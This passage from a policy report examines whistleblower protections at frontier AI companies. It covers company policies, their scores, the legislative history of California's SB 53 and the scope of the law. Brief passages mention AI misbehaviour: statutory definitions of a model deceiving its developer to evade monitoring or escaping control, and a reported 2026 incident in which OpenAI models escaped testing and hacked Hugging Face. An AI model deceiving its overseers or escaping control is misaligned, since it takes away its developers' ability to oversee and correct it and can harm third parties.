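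Achiam's second worry was that confidential information from these companies can be dangerous to release, however good the employee's intentions. An employee might reveal a way to remove a model's safeguards, or details of how it could help someone make a biological weapon. The letter contains no exception for hazardous information, only the general condition that employees avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

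That condition would often be enough. An employee can tell a reporter that a model failed a biological weapons test without handing over the model's answers. But a company can deny a claim made without evidence, as Microsoft did about Bing, and the employee then has a reason to release more evidence. A confidential recipient with technical staff could look at the evidence without publishing it. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), LawAI proposed a government hotline or office for this purpose, and argued that it would also reduce the risk of trade secrets reaching competitors. Such an office would remove much of the need for public disclosure, as long as it had the power to act on reports and staff who understood them.

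The third objection was about trust between colleagues. Achiam predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might wreck a launch or attack it afterwards. Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had asked for her view on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay the launch. She said they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable.

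Askell's answer covers objections raised inside the company, where nobody's secrets were at stake, but Achiam also feared that people would take what they had heard in the meeting to the press. If he is right, the principle could make AI less safe, because researchers whose colleagues keep them out of meetings will notice fewer dangers. If staff used the right only after other routes had failed, it would seldom come up, and colleagues might stop worrying about it. But they would still have to trust the judgement of the least careful person in the room. Neither Achiam nor Askell offered evidence beyond their own experience, and the question remains open.

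Mowshowitz took a position between them. He thought the principle as written would do more harm than good, and that no company could credibly promise not to retaliate. But he considered it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist someone who sounds an alarm. Beyond that, he preferred an honour system, in which a person who believes the danger is great enough breaks the rules and accepts the consequences.

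An honour system would discourage frivolous leaks, but it would also leave the public dependent on people who can afford to lose their jobs. Kokotajlo's choice to risk most of his family's wealth was unusual. A willingness to make sacrifices also doesn't show that someone is right about a technical question. Kokotajlo's behaviour fits the honour system only loosely, since he did not reveal confidential information.

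### What trade secret law already allows

The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects employees from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers trade secrets in a court filing made under seal. Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or attorney's fees from that employee in a federal trade secret case.

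The Act weakens the claim that any right to disclose secrets would be reckless. Congress allowed secrets to leave a company without its permission, but controlled the danger by limiting who may receive them and for what purpose. This approach suits regulators, who are one of the audiences in the letter's anonymous process.

The immunity covers little else that the signatories wanted. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, and it covers disclosures to an independent organisation such as METR only if the employee goes through a lawyer or official. The researcher who fears a lawful training run would also have no immunity for sending its technical details to the Attorney General, because the researcher does not suspect a violation of law. If a new law made the training run illegal, the immunity would cover that disclosure. Mowshowitz made a similar point about whistleblower protection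 in general, saying that better regulation expands what employees can report.

The Act also protects only against liability under trade secret law. It does not prohibit an employer from firing the whistleblower, and it does not expressly cover breach-of-contract claims. Much of what a worried employee would want to disclose, such as a record of a meeting where managers cut testing time, may be confidential without being a trade secret.

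### How far companies protect public disclosure

None of the five large Western developers appears to have published a policy that grants what the signatories asked for on public disclosure. The Future of Life Institute scores companies on protecting responsible disclosure to the media when internal and regulatory channels have failed or the danger is imminent. In July 2026, Google scored 10, OpenAI 5, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI 0. Google's policy is not public, so its score rests largely on its own answers to the institute, and outsiders cannot check the policy's conditions.

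OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. Under European law, an OpenAI employee in Ireland could therefore be protected for giving an interview that might get a colleague in San Francisco dismissed.

OpenAI's survey answer makes its policy sound more protective than it is. Asked whether it protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups, the company chose the option for full protection. Its added note accurately says that the policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws.

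### Which policies are public, and how good are they?

OpenAI was the first of these companies to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and the only one for more than a year. In July 2025 AIWI started a campaign for the others to do the same, backed by more than thirty signatories, including Russell and Lessig, according to its press release *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). The campaigners argued that companies would lose little by publishing these policies, which contain procedures and guarantees but no trade secrets. Outsiders could then find restrictive terms before an employee had to rely on the policy. Companies in other industries, such as the chip equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs.

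Anthropic followed in December 2025 with its policy on breaches of the RSP. Google, Meta and xAI had not published theirs when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

| Company | Public policy? | Coverage | Future of Life Institute score, July 2026 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In part | Breaches of the RSP; a broader policy on law and company rules is internal | 5.7 |
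| Google (including DeepMind) | No | The public code of conduct describes reporting channels and bans retaliation | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Misconduct and AI safety concerns, including breaches of its Preparedness Framework | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | A public code of conduct refers to an internal policy; AI risk procedures are in development | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | A public statement that staff may tell agencies about imminent threats to public safety | 1.0 |

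OpenAI's first policy was three pages long. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for offering few specific guarantees and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a whistleblower. The January 2026 revision gave Compliance the central role, made AI safety a separate category and added timetables. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within thirty. For retaliation and some other complaints, it may also check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. The timetable does not apply to AI safety concerns. For those, OpenAI promises only that Compliance will say when its review is over.

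AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. But it found no appeal process, little evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no reporting on how the system performs. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the campaign may deserve only part of the credit.

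Anthropic's published policy is narrower, but it covers reports that the company has misled outside evaluators or suppressed safety results, and the company promises to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews. AIWI wrote that Anthropic was the first to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That may be too generous, since California had passed SB 53 three months earlier, although the law does not require companies to publish these policies. The policy's scope also depends on the RSP, which Anthropic writes and can change. If the company drops a commitment from the RSP, as it did in 2026 with parts of its promise to pause development, employees can no longer use the published policy to report that the company broke that commitment, though the unpublished policy may cover some of these cases.

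The gap between the top three scores in the table means very little. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy plainly describes such a system. The overall score averages five category scores, and full marks on this one item would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Anthropic and Google.

Scores also rise when companies answer questions, because the institute gives no points where it has no information. Meta scored 2.2 in the institute's November *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and 4.7 in July 2026. Its answers were missing from the survey published with the earlier edition but present in the later one, so some of the improvement is probably better disclosure rather than better protection. The institute warned that Meta's enforcement of its non-disparagement agreement undermines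 its reasonable scores on paper. In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private, so the policy could be better than xAI's low score suggests.

None of the companies does well by the standards of other industries. The institute's earlier *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) gave a score of 8.35 to ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. The institute may have changed its method since then, so the comparison is rough. In 2026 every company scored 0 for both tracking the results of its system and independent certification.

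A good internal policy could even put employees at greater risk if it persuades them to report where the law does not protect them. AIWI notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most people report internally first. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three quarters of those who received its rewards had done so. The two figures describe different groups, so they cannot show how much danger internal reporting adds. Still, AIWI advises staff with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before using any company channel.

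The signatories had asked the companies to commit themselves, and a policy is a weak commitment. According to AIWI, an internal policy does not normally give employees rights they can enforce in court unless it says so explicitly, and the at-will terms in American employment contracts usually leave management free to decide. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's policy extending its ban on retaliation beyond what the law already requires. If OpenAI dismissed someone for a safety report that no statute protected, that person might have no legal claim even if they could show that the company had broken its own policy.

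## How did the request become California law?

Company policies gave employees few rights they could enforce, so a dependable right to warn required a law. When the open letter appeared in June 2024, the California Legislature was already considering SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill with whistleblower protections, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that included narrower whistleblower protections.

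### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these rules. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

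The whistleblower clauses were a small part of this. SB 1047 would have let employees report breaches to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General, according to a September 2025 comparison with SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom that investigated how SB 53 changed, reported that the clauses also covered contractors, advisers and board members.

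OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, and two of its former employees responded on 22 August 2024 with *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They told Newsom and the Legislature's leaders that staff would be the first to know if a developer was doing something seriously unsafe. They cited OpenAI's exit agreements as an example of what a company had done without whistleblower protections in place. They also alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety procedures by releasing GPT-4 in India. California's general whistleblower statute would probably not have protected someone who reported such a violation.

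Saunders and Kokotajlo had already accepted narrower protections than they first requested. In June they had asked companies not to punish employees who disclosed confidential information publicly as a last resort. In August they praised SB 1047 for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", which they considered part of a careful balance between protecting whistleblowers and protecting companies' intellectual property.

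Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

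Newsom did not mention the whistleblower clauses when he vetoed the bill, so he gave Wiener no reason to leave them out of the next one. His silence doesn't prove that he approved of them, because a governor who vetoes a whole bill need not comment on every part of it. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### What the expert panel advised

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their final report in June 2025.

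The experts valued whistleblowers because they could reveal information that companies might otherwise keep to themselves. They compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Since many existing laws focus on illegal conduct, the experts suggested that legislators "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, and pointed to the "good faith" standard for reporting risks in cybersecurity.

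The panel's advice on whom to protect was cautious. It saw stronger accountability as a benefit of wider coverage, but noted that wider coverage might burden companies. The San Francisco Public Press makes this advice sound firmer than it was by reporting that the panel recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. SB 53's final text departs from the broad option the panel described, but the panel never set a minimum that the bill failed to meet.

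### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a one-sentence statement of intent. The first substantive version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) as amended on 27 February, proposed planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that could not afford their own. It also proposed protections for whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model.

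That draft covered all employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on managing risk. They could report a "critical risk" of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, whether or not anyone had broken a law. They could also report false or misleading statements about how the company managed such risks. The draft required developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reported a concern.

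Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode, a youth-led AI policy organisation; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action. In a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, a coalition including the sponsors argued that AI companies' confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements often restrict nearly every disclosure that the law does not explicitly protect. If so, a new legal protection would also expand what employees could disclose under those agreements. The coalition added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so the required channel would mostly make an emerging practice mandatory.

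The committee received no timely opposition to this version, and the full Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May. After the expert panel reported in June, Wiener greatly expanded the bill. The July text required big developers to publish safety protocols and risk assessments and to report serious incidents to the state. Amendments that month added independent audits from 2030. Industry groups then began to object.

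The whistleblower protections were also at their broadest in July. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis that month describes a new clause that barred developers from using contracts or policies to stop outside organisations working on catastrophic risk, or their staff, from reporting to the authorities. This could have helped outside evaluators whose contracts with a developer restricted what they could disclose. As the committee summarised it, the clause did not forbid developers from dropping an evaluator that had reported them.

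Most of the narrowing came at the end of the session, in amendments dated 5 September.

| Version | Who could report a catastrophic danger | What they could report |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | All employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers working on risk | A risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; false statements about managing it |
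| July 2025 | Employees and contractors, plus outside organisations working on catastrophic risk and their staff | A catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds; breaches of the bill's transparency rules |
| 5 September 2025 (final) | Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, now set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; breaches of the bill's rules |

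An Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version still described protections for employees and contractors. The 5 September version no longer covered contractors, and it removed the specific protection for reporting catastrophic risks from most employees. An engineer at an AI company who had no safety duties but came across an alarming test result would have had that protection under the February version but not under the 5 September one.

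Other changes broadened the protections. The threshold for catastrophic harm fell from 100 people to 50. The February draft banned rules and policies that prevented reports, and by July the ban also covered contracts, which OpenAI had used to silence departing staff. Both changes stayed in the final law. The September amendments also applied the whistleblower protections to every company above the computing threshold, including those with annual revenue below $500 million.

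The final bill created other legal duties, and breaking them violates California law. LawAI points out that any employee who reports such a violation has whistleblower protection, whatever their job. The narrow definition therefore matters most when a danger involves no legal violation, which is the situation that prompted the request for a new law.

### Who asked for the narrower protections?

The Assembly privacy committee listed the removal of contractors among changes made to "address opposition concerns", but did not name the opponents who had asked for it.

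The closest documentary evidence is a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and other business groups, reproduced in the committee's July analysis. The groups feared that staff could abuse the protections and harm a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property or reputation. They wrote that even limiting the protections to corporate officers and people who worked on critical risk might cover too many people, because anyone who tested models or worked on trust and safety could qualify. This resembles the concern behind the September text, but the groups did not propose the definition that the Legislature adopted.

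They had a different complaint about contractors, which was that calling them "employees" might later cause confusion about who counts as an employee. They suggested a new term, "covered person", for both employees and contractors. Wiener could have met that objection and still protected contractors, but the final text used a similar term, "covered employee", and left contractors out.

AI companies also pressed for changes in private. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that the companies had urged Wiener's team to consider the harm to their business and public image if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi defended the result as balancing public protection against the companies' legitimate concern for their secrets. This account is good evidence of pressure from the companies because a sponsor had little reason to invent it, but Gandhi did not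 say which companies had asked for what.

At a committee hearing on 11 September, Adam Billen of Encode said the last amendments came out of negotiations with Governor Newsom's administration and other stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener gave a similar account. He went through many of the amendments but did not mention the removal of contractors or the new limit on which employees could report catastrophic risks, both of which were in the committee's written analysis.

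When the Public Press later asked Wiener to explain the late changes, he said he could not recall the details. His office would not name the people involved, and the Senate withheld any direct communications with him, citing a legal exemption. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, but this does not establish who proposed the narrower definition.

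### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly privacy committee's September list of SB 53 supporters. In a letter the committee quoted, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said the bill would make official what it and many competitors already did, including publishing safety policies and test results. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on these practices. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for Congress. The argument about competition is sound, though it also suits a company that already pays for these practices.

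Other supporters included labour unions, privacy campaigners, children's advocates, AI safety groups and the University of California. Some had backed earlier drafts largely for their whistleblower provisions and were unhappy with the final provisions. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that her group had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections.

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. They accused Wiener of rewriting whistleblower law for "just one industry". They argued that existing law covered AI because it protected reports of illegal conduct and unsafe workplaces, and they cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to the public. These arguments did not rebut the case for the bill, which was about lawful dangers to the wider public.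 Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections mainly concern corporate fraud.

Their better argument was about uncertainty. A ban on specific conduct gives employees and companies a fairly clear line, but AI researchers may sincerely disagree about whether an experiment is dangerous. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, similarly warned that whistleblowers could interpret "catastrophic risk" subjectively. SB 53's reasonable cause requirement protects companies from claims based on careless reports, but it can't remove this uncertainty, some of which is unavoidable in any law that protects warnings about dangers that aren't illegal.

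After the September concessions, a CalChamber representative told the hearing that the group still opposed the bill unless it was amended, and TechNet agreed. The committee's Republican vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether people with bad intentions would care about following the law. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, answered that such people would not identify themselves, which was why well-meaning insiders needed protection. The committee approved the bill 12–1. The Assembly passed it 45–7 the next day, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

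### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the Legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI served a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's plan to restructure itself.

Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill to give his full account, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. He said a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages, including any with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He believed OpenAI was using the Musk case to intimidate critics. Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had no part in SB 53, and that Encode would readily have said so. His lawyers objected to handing over his private communications, and he said OpenAI never replied.

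Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena routine. He said Encode had entered the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing who funded it, and OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with a competitor. Kwon also said that deputies often serve legal papers part-time, and that the law firm had told OpenAI someone had called Calvin beforehand. He denied that the company had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards. Calvin also disputed this, saying OpenAI had asked Newsom to exempt any company that did evaluation work with the federal government, which he thought would have gutted the bill.

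Kwon published the nine requests so that people could judge for themselves. Most concern Musk, which supports his account. But the seventh covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentions Musk only as one example of what to include. Kwon replied that lawyers usually start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate something narrower. Even so, if OpenAI was interested only in Musk's role, it could have limited the request to him.

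The text shows that OpenAI asked for far more than it needed to find out whether Musk was behind the bill. This doesn't prove that the company meant to intimidate anyone, since lawyers often ask for too much. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI, considers the seventh request indefensible. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another group critical of the restructuring, received a similar subpoena, although he said neither he nor his organisation was involved in the Musk case. Kwon pointed out that Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53.

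The subpoena does not appear to have changed the bill, and Encode remained a sponsor, but the subpoena could still discourage whistleblowers. Its seventh request was broad enough to cover messages from an OpenAI employee who had told Encode why the law was needed. SB 53 would not have kept those messages from OpenAI. It protects reports to managers and public authorities, not conversations with campaigners.

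### How much of the letter survived

SB 53 most fully met the request to protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Every version of the bill from February onwards protected some of these reports. The bill also took up the request for an anonymous channel, by requiring large developers to run one internally. None of these versions included the independent organisation that the signatories wanted to receive the anonymous reports.

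Only part of the ban on silencing critics became law. Developers may not use contracts to block protected reports, but the law doesn't generally forbid non-disparagement agreements. From the start, Wiener left out protection for employees who tell the public, so the companies did not have to negotiate its removal. The request for a culture of open criticism would have been hard to write into law.

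The whistleblower clauses probably passed because they required so little of companies. A ban on retaliation costs a developer almost nothing unless it wants to punish someone, whereas it has to pay for each required audit. The clauses also did not require the state to decide which models were too dangerous to release. The expert panel had supported broader protection, and several companies already had internal reporting channels. The lack of opposition in the spring fits this explanation, although some business groups may have overlooked a small bill.

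Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do less to explain why he signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for singling out the largest models, yet SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and applied its strictest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. CalChamber and its allies pointed out this inconsistency, but he signed the bill. The burden on developers had changed much more. SB 53 had no oversight board, mandatory shutdown capability or power to block a release, and it no longer included the audits planned for 2030. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million since July.

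## Who can report what, and to whom, under SB 53?

SB 53's whistleblower protections, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. They add to the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, under which any employee may report a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. Only "covered employees", whose work concerns serious AI incidents, may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

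### What any employee may report

SB 53 widened the first level by giving developers new duties they can break. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

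These duties can make it illegal for a developer to break a promise, which helps in cases like Jacob Hilton's example of rushed safety tests. If a large developer now breaks a testing commitment in its published framework, any employee with reasonable cause to believe it has done so may report it to a government agency. The developer can still weaken the commitment if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

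Covered employees have the rights in both columns of the table below. The first column follows the text of section 1102.5 in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024).

| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employees only (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | A violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a danger from a catastrophic risk, lawful or not |
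| Recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency; a superior; a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem; a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Restrictions the employer may not impose | Rules and policies that prevent reports | Rules, policies and contracts that prevent reports |
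| Trade secrets | No protection for breaching their confidentiality | No such exception |
| Relatives of the whistleblower | Protected from retaliation | Not mentioned |

The difference shown in the trade secrets row could decide a case. Suppose an engineer and a covered employee both send the Attorney General the same secret test results to show that the company broke its framework. The company could use the trade secret exception against the engineer but not against the covered employee, because section 1107.1 contains no such exception. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may still be at risk under federal law, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a court would have to decide whether that happens here.

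### Who is a covered employee?

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
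- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Companies must report almost the same incidents to the state, except for a theft of weights that costs money but injures nobody, which the Labor Code's list includes. LawAI points out that including such thefts could extend coverage to a large share of a company's staff, because anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing them. On a narrow reading, only the team that handles catastrophic risks would qualify. LawAI thinks that most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

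Courts must interpret the Act liberally, which favours the broad reading. But the Legislature replaced "employee" with a special category in its last amendments, so it must have meant to leave many people out.

The duty to inform staff of their rights may settle in practice whether some employees are covered. A frontier developer can display a notice at every workplace, as long as new and remote staff get an equivalent one, or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. A company that sends written notices has to decide who is covered, while one that displays a notice can leave that question open until there is a dispute. An employee who has acknowledged a written notice would have good evidence if the company later argued that their job fell outside the definition.

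Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the limit to the San Francisco Public Press, arguing that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against the companies. LawAI also sees an advantage, since the people responsible for handling serious incidents are probably the best judges of them. But the reasonable cause test already excludes poorly founded reports, whoever makes them, and an unclear limit can also deter protected employees from reporting.

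The employer has to be covered too. In January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The actual number was probably higher, because companies seldom publish how much computing they use. Anthropic, in its letter to the Assembly privacy committee, had described itself as a company the bill would govern. At the September 2025 hearing that CalMatters transcribed, Wiener told legislators that the whistleblower protections also applied to smaller models. That is true of smaller models made by a frontier developer, but section 1107.1 does not cover a company that has never begun training a model above the threshold.

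### What makes a risk catastrophic?

A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on a model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, and must come from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
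- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some very large harms fall outside this definition. LawAI's example is a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate accidents, none of which passes the threshold alone. LawAI also reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. A court might still include an attack in which someone chooses the target and then leaves the model to work alone, since that is hardly meaningful oversight.

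The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from sources other than AI models. It excludes harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of equity does not count towards the $1 billion.

The most disputed exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that lawful federal activity can still be dangerous, as the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were. The Public Press noted that the Defense Department had announced partnerships with four leading AI companies two months before the Legislature added the exclusion. The Legislature may have wanted to avoid a constitutional challenge, since California has little power to regulate the federal government. But protecting a company's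 employee who tells a federal agency about a danger would have been a much smaller intrusion than regulating the government itself.

SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger from a catastrophic risk before any harm has occurred. The Public Press reported that employees are protected only after someone has been hurt, unless they accurately predict a catastrophe, but this confuses two definitions. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which do involve actual harm, determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

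Under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial" and that the risk meets the definition. General unease about AI would not be enough, but a prediction that turns out wrong can still qualify. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, though the statute does not require such proof. LawAI still worries that the threshold is so hard to calculate that employees will keep quiet. This seems likely for new kinds of risk, where even experts cannot roughly estimate casualties.

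Covered employees manage some risks that they have no protection for reporting. Loss of control that injures one person is a critical safety incident, so an employee who works to prevent it is covered. But if the company ignores that employee's warning, section 1107.1 protects a report to the Attorney General only if the risk could harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law had not covered the hack, and Wiener called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control that injures nobody is generally not a critical safety incident. A covered employee could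 still have reported the danger that such an escape revealed if they had reasonable cause to believe that another could be catastrophic. Other staff would have needed to suspect that a law had been broken, such as one against computer crime.

### Where a report may go

Employees can report internally or externally, and don't have to go to their manager first. "Attorney General" means California's, since the Act elsewhere requires the Attorney General to report to the state Legislature and the Governor, though Luskin finds the term unclear. The Act does leave "federal authority" undefined, and both Luskin and LawAI doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress.

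Section 1107.1 does not list the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) as a recipient of protected reports, even though companies send their incident reports there. Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident confidentially through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who uses the portal if they reasonably believe the company broke the law, for example by missing the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. An employee who reports on the third day may have no violation to cite, unless the danger was imminent and the 24-hour deadline applied. A covered employee who wants protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law can report it to the Attorney General instead.

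Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly privacy committee, the hotline law already requires officials to keep the caller's identity and information confidential, but only during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. LawAI and Luskin are therefore partly right to criticise SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality to people who report to the state.

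Neither section protects an employee who tells the press, the public, a campaign group or an outside evaluator. LawAI notes that this holds even when the danger is imminent. The risk of leaking hazardous details and trade secrets is a reason to exclude the press, but a much weaker reason to exclude an outside evaluator who has already promised the company confidentiality.

### The anonymous internal channel

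Large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, must run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person every month on its investigation and what it has done in response, so it needs a way to reply to someone it cannot identify. OpenAI's published timetable for updates does not apply to AI safety concerns, so its covered employees are entitled to more under the statute than under that policy.

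The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. LawAI considers the quarterly briefing the most important feature because it lets the board check how well the channel works. The briefing also makes it hard for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

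The Act does not explain what makes a process "reasonable". LawAI warns that employees may not trust a channel run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. The Act also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report, and there may be few people to suspect if only covered employees can use the channel.

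The channel also has a lower standard of belief than the ban on retaliation. An employee may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded worry has therefore used the channel properly, but LawAI thinks they would have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished them.

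Each standard has a sensible purpose. A low bar for the channel encourages people to raise half-formed concerns early, when a company can check them with little effort. A higher bar for lawsuits stops employees from using a careless accusation as protection against dismissal. The Legislature could have kept both standards and still forbidden companies to punish anyone for using the channel in good faith.

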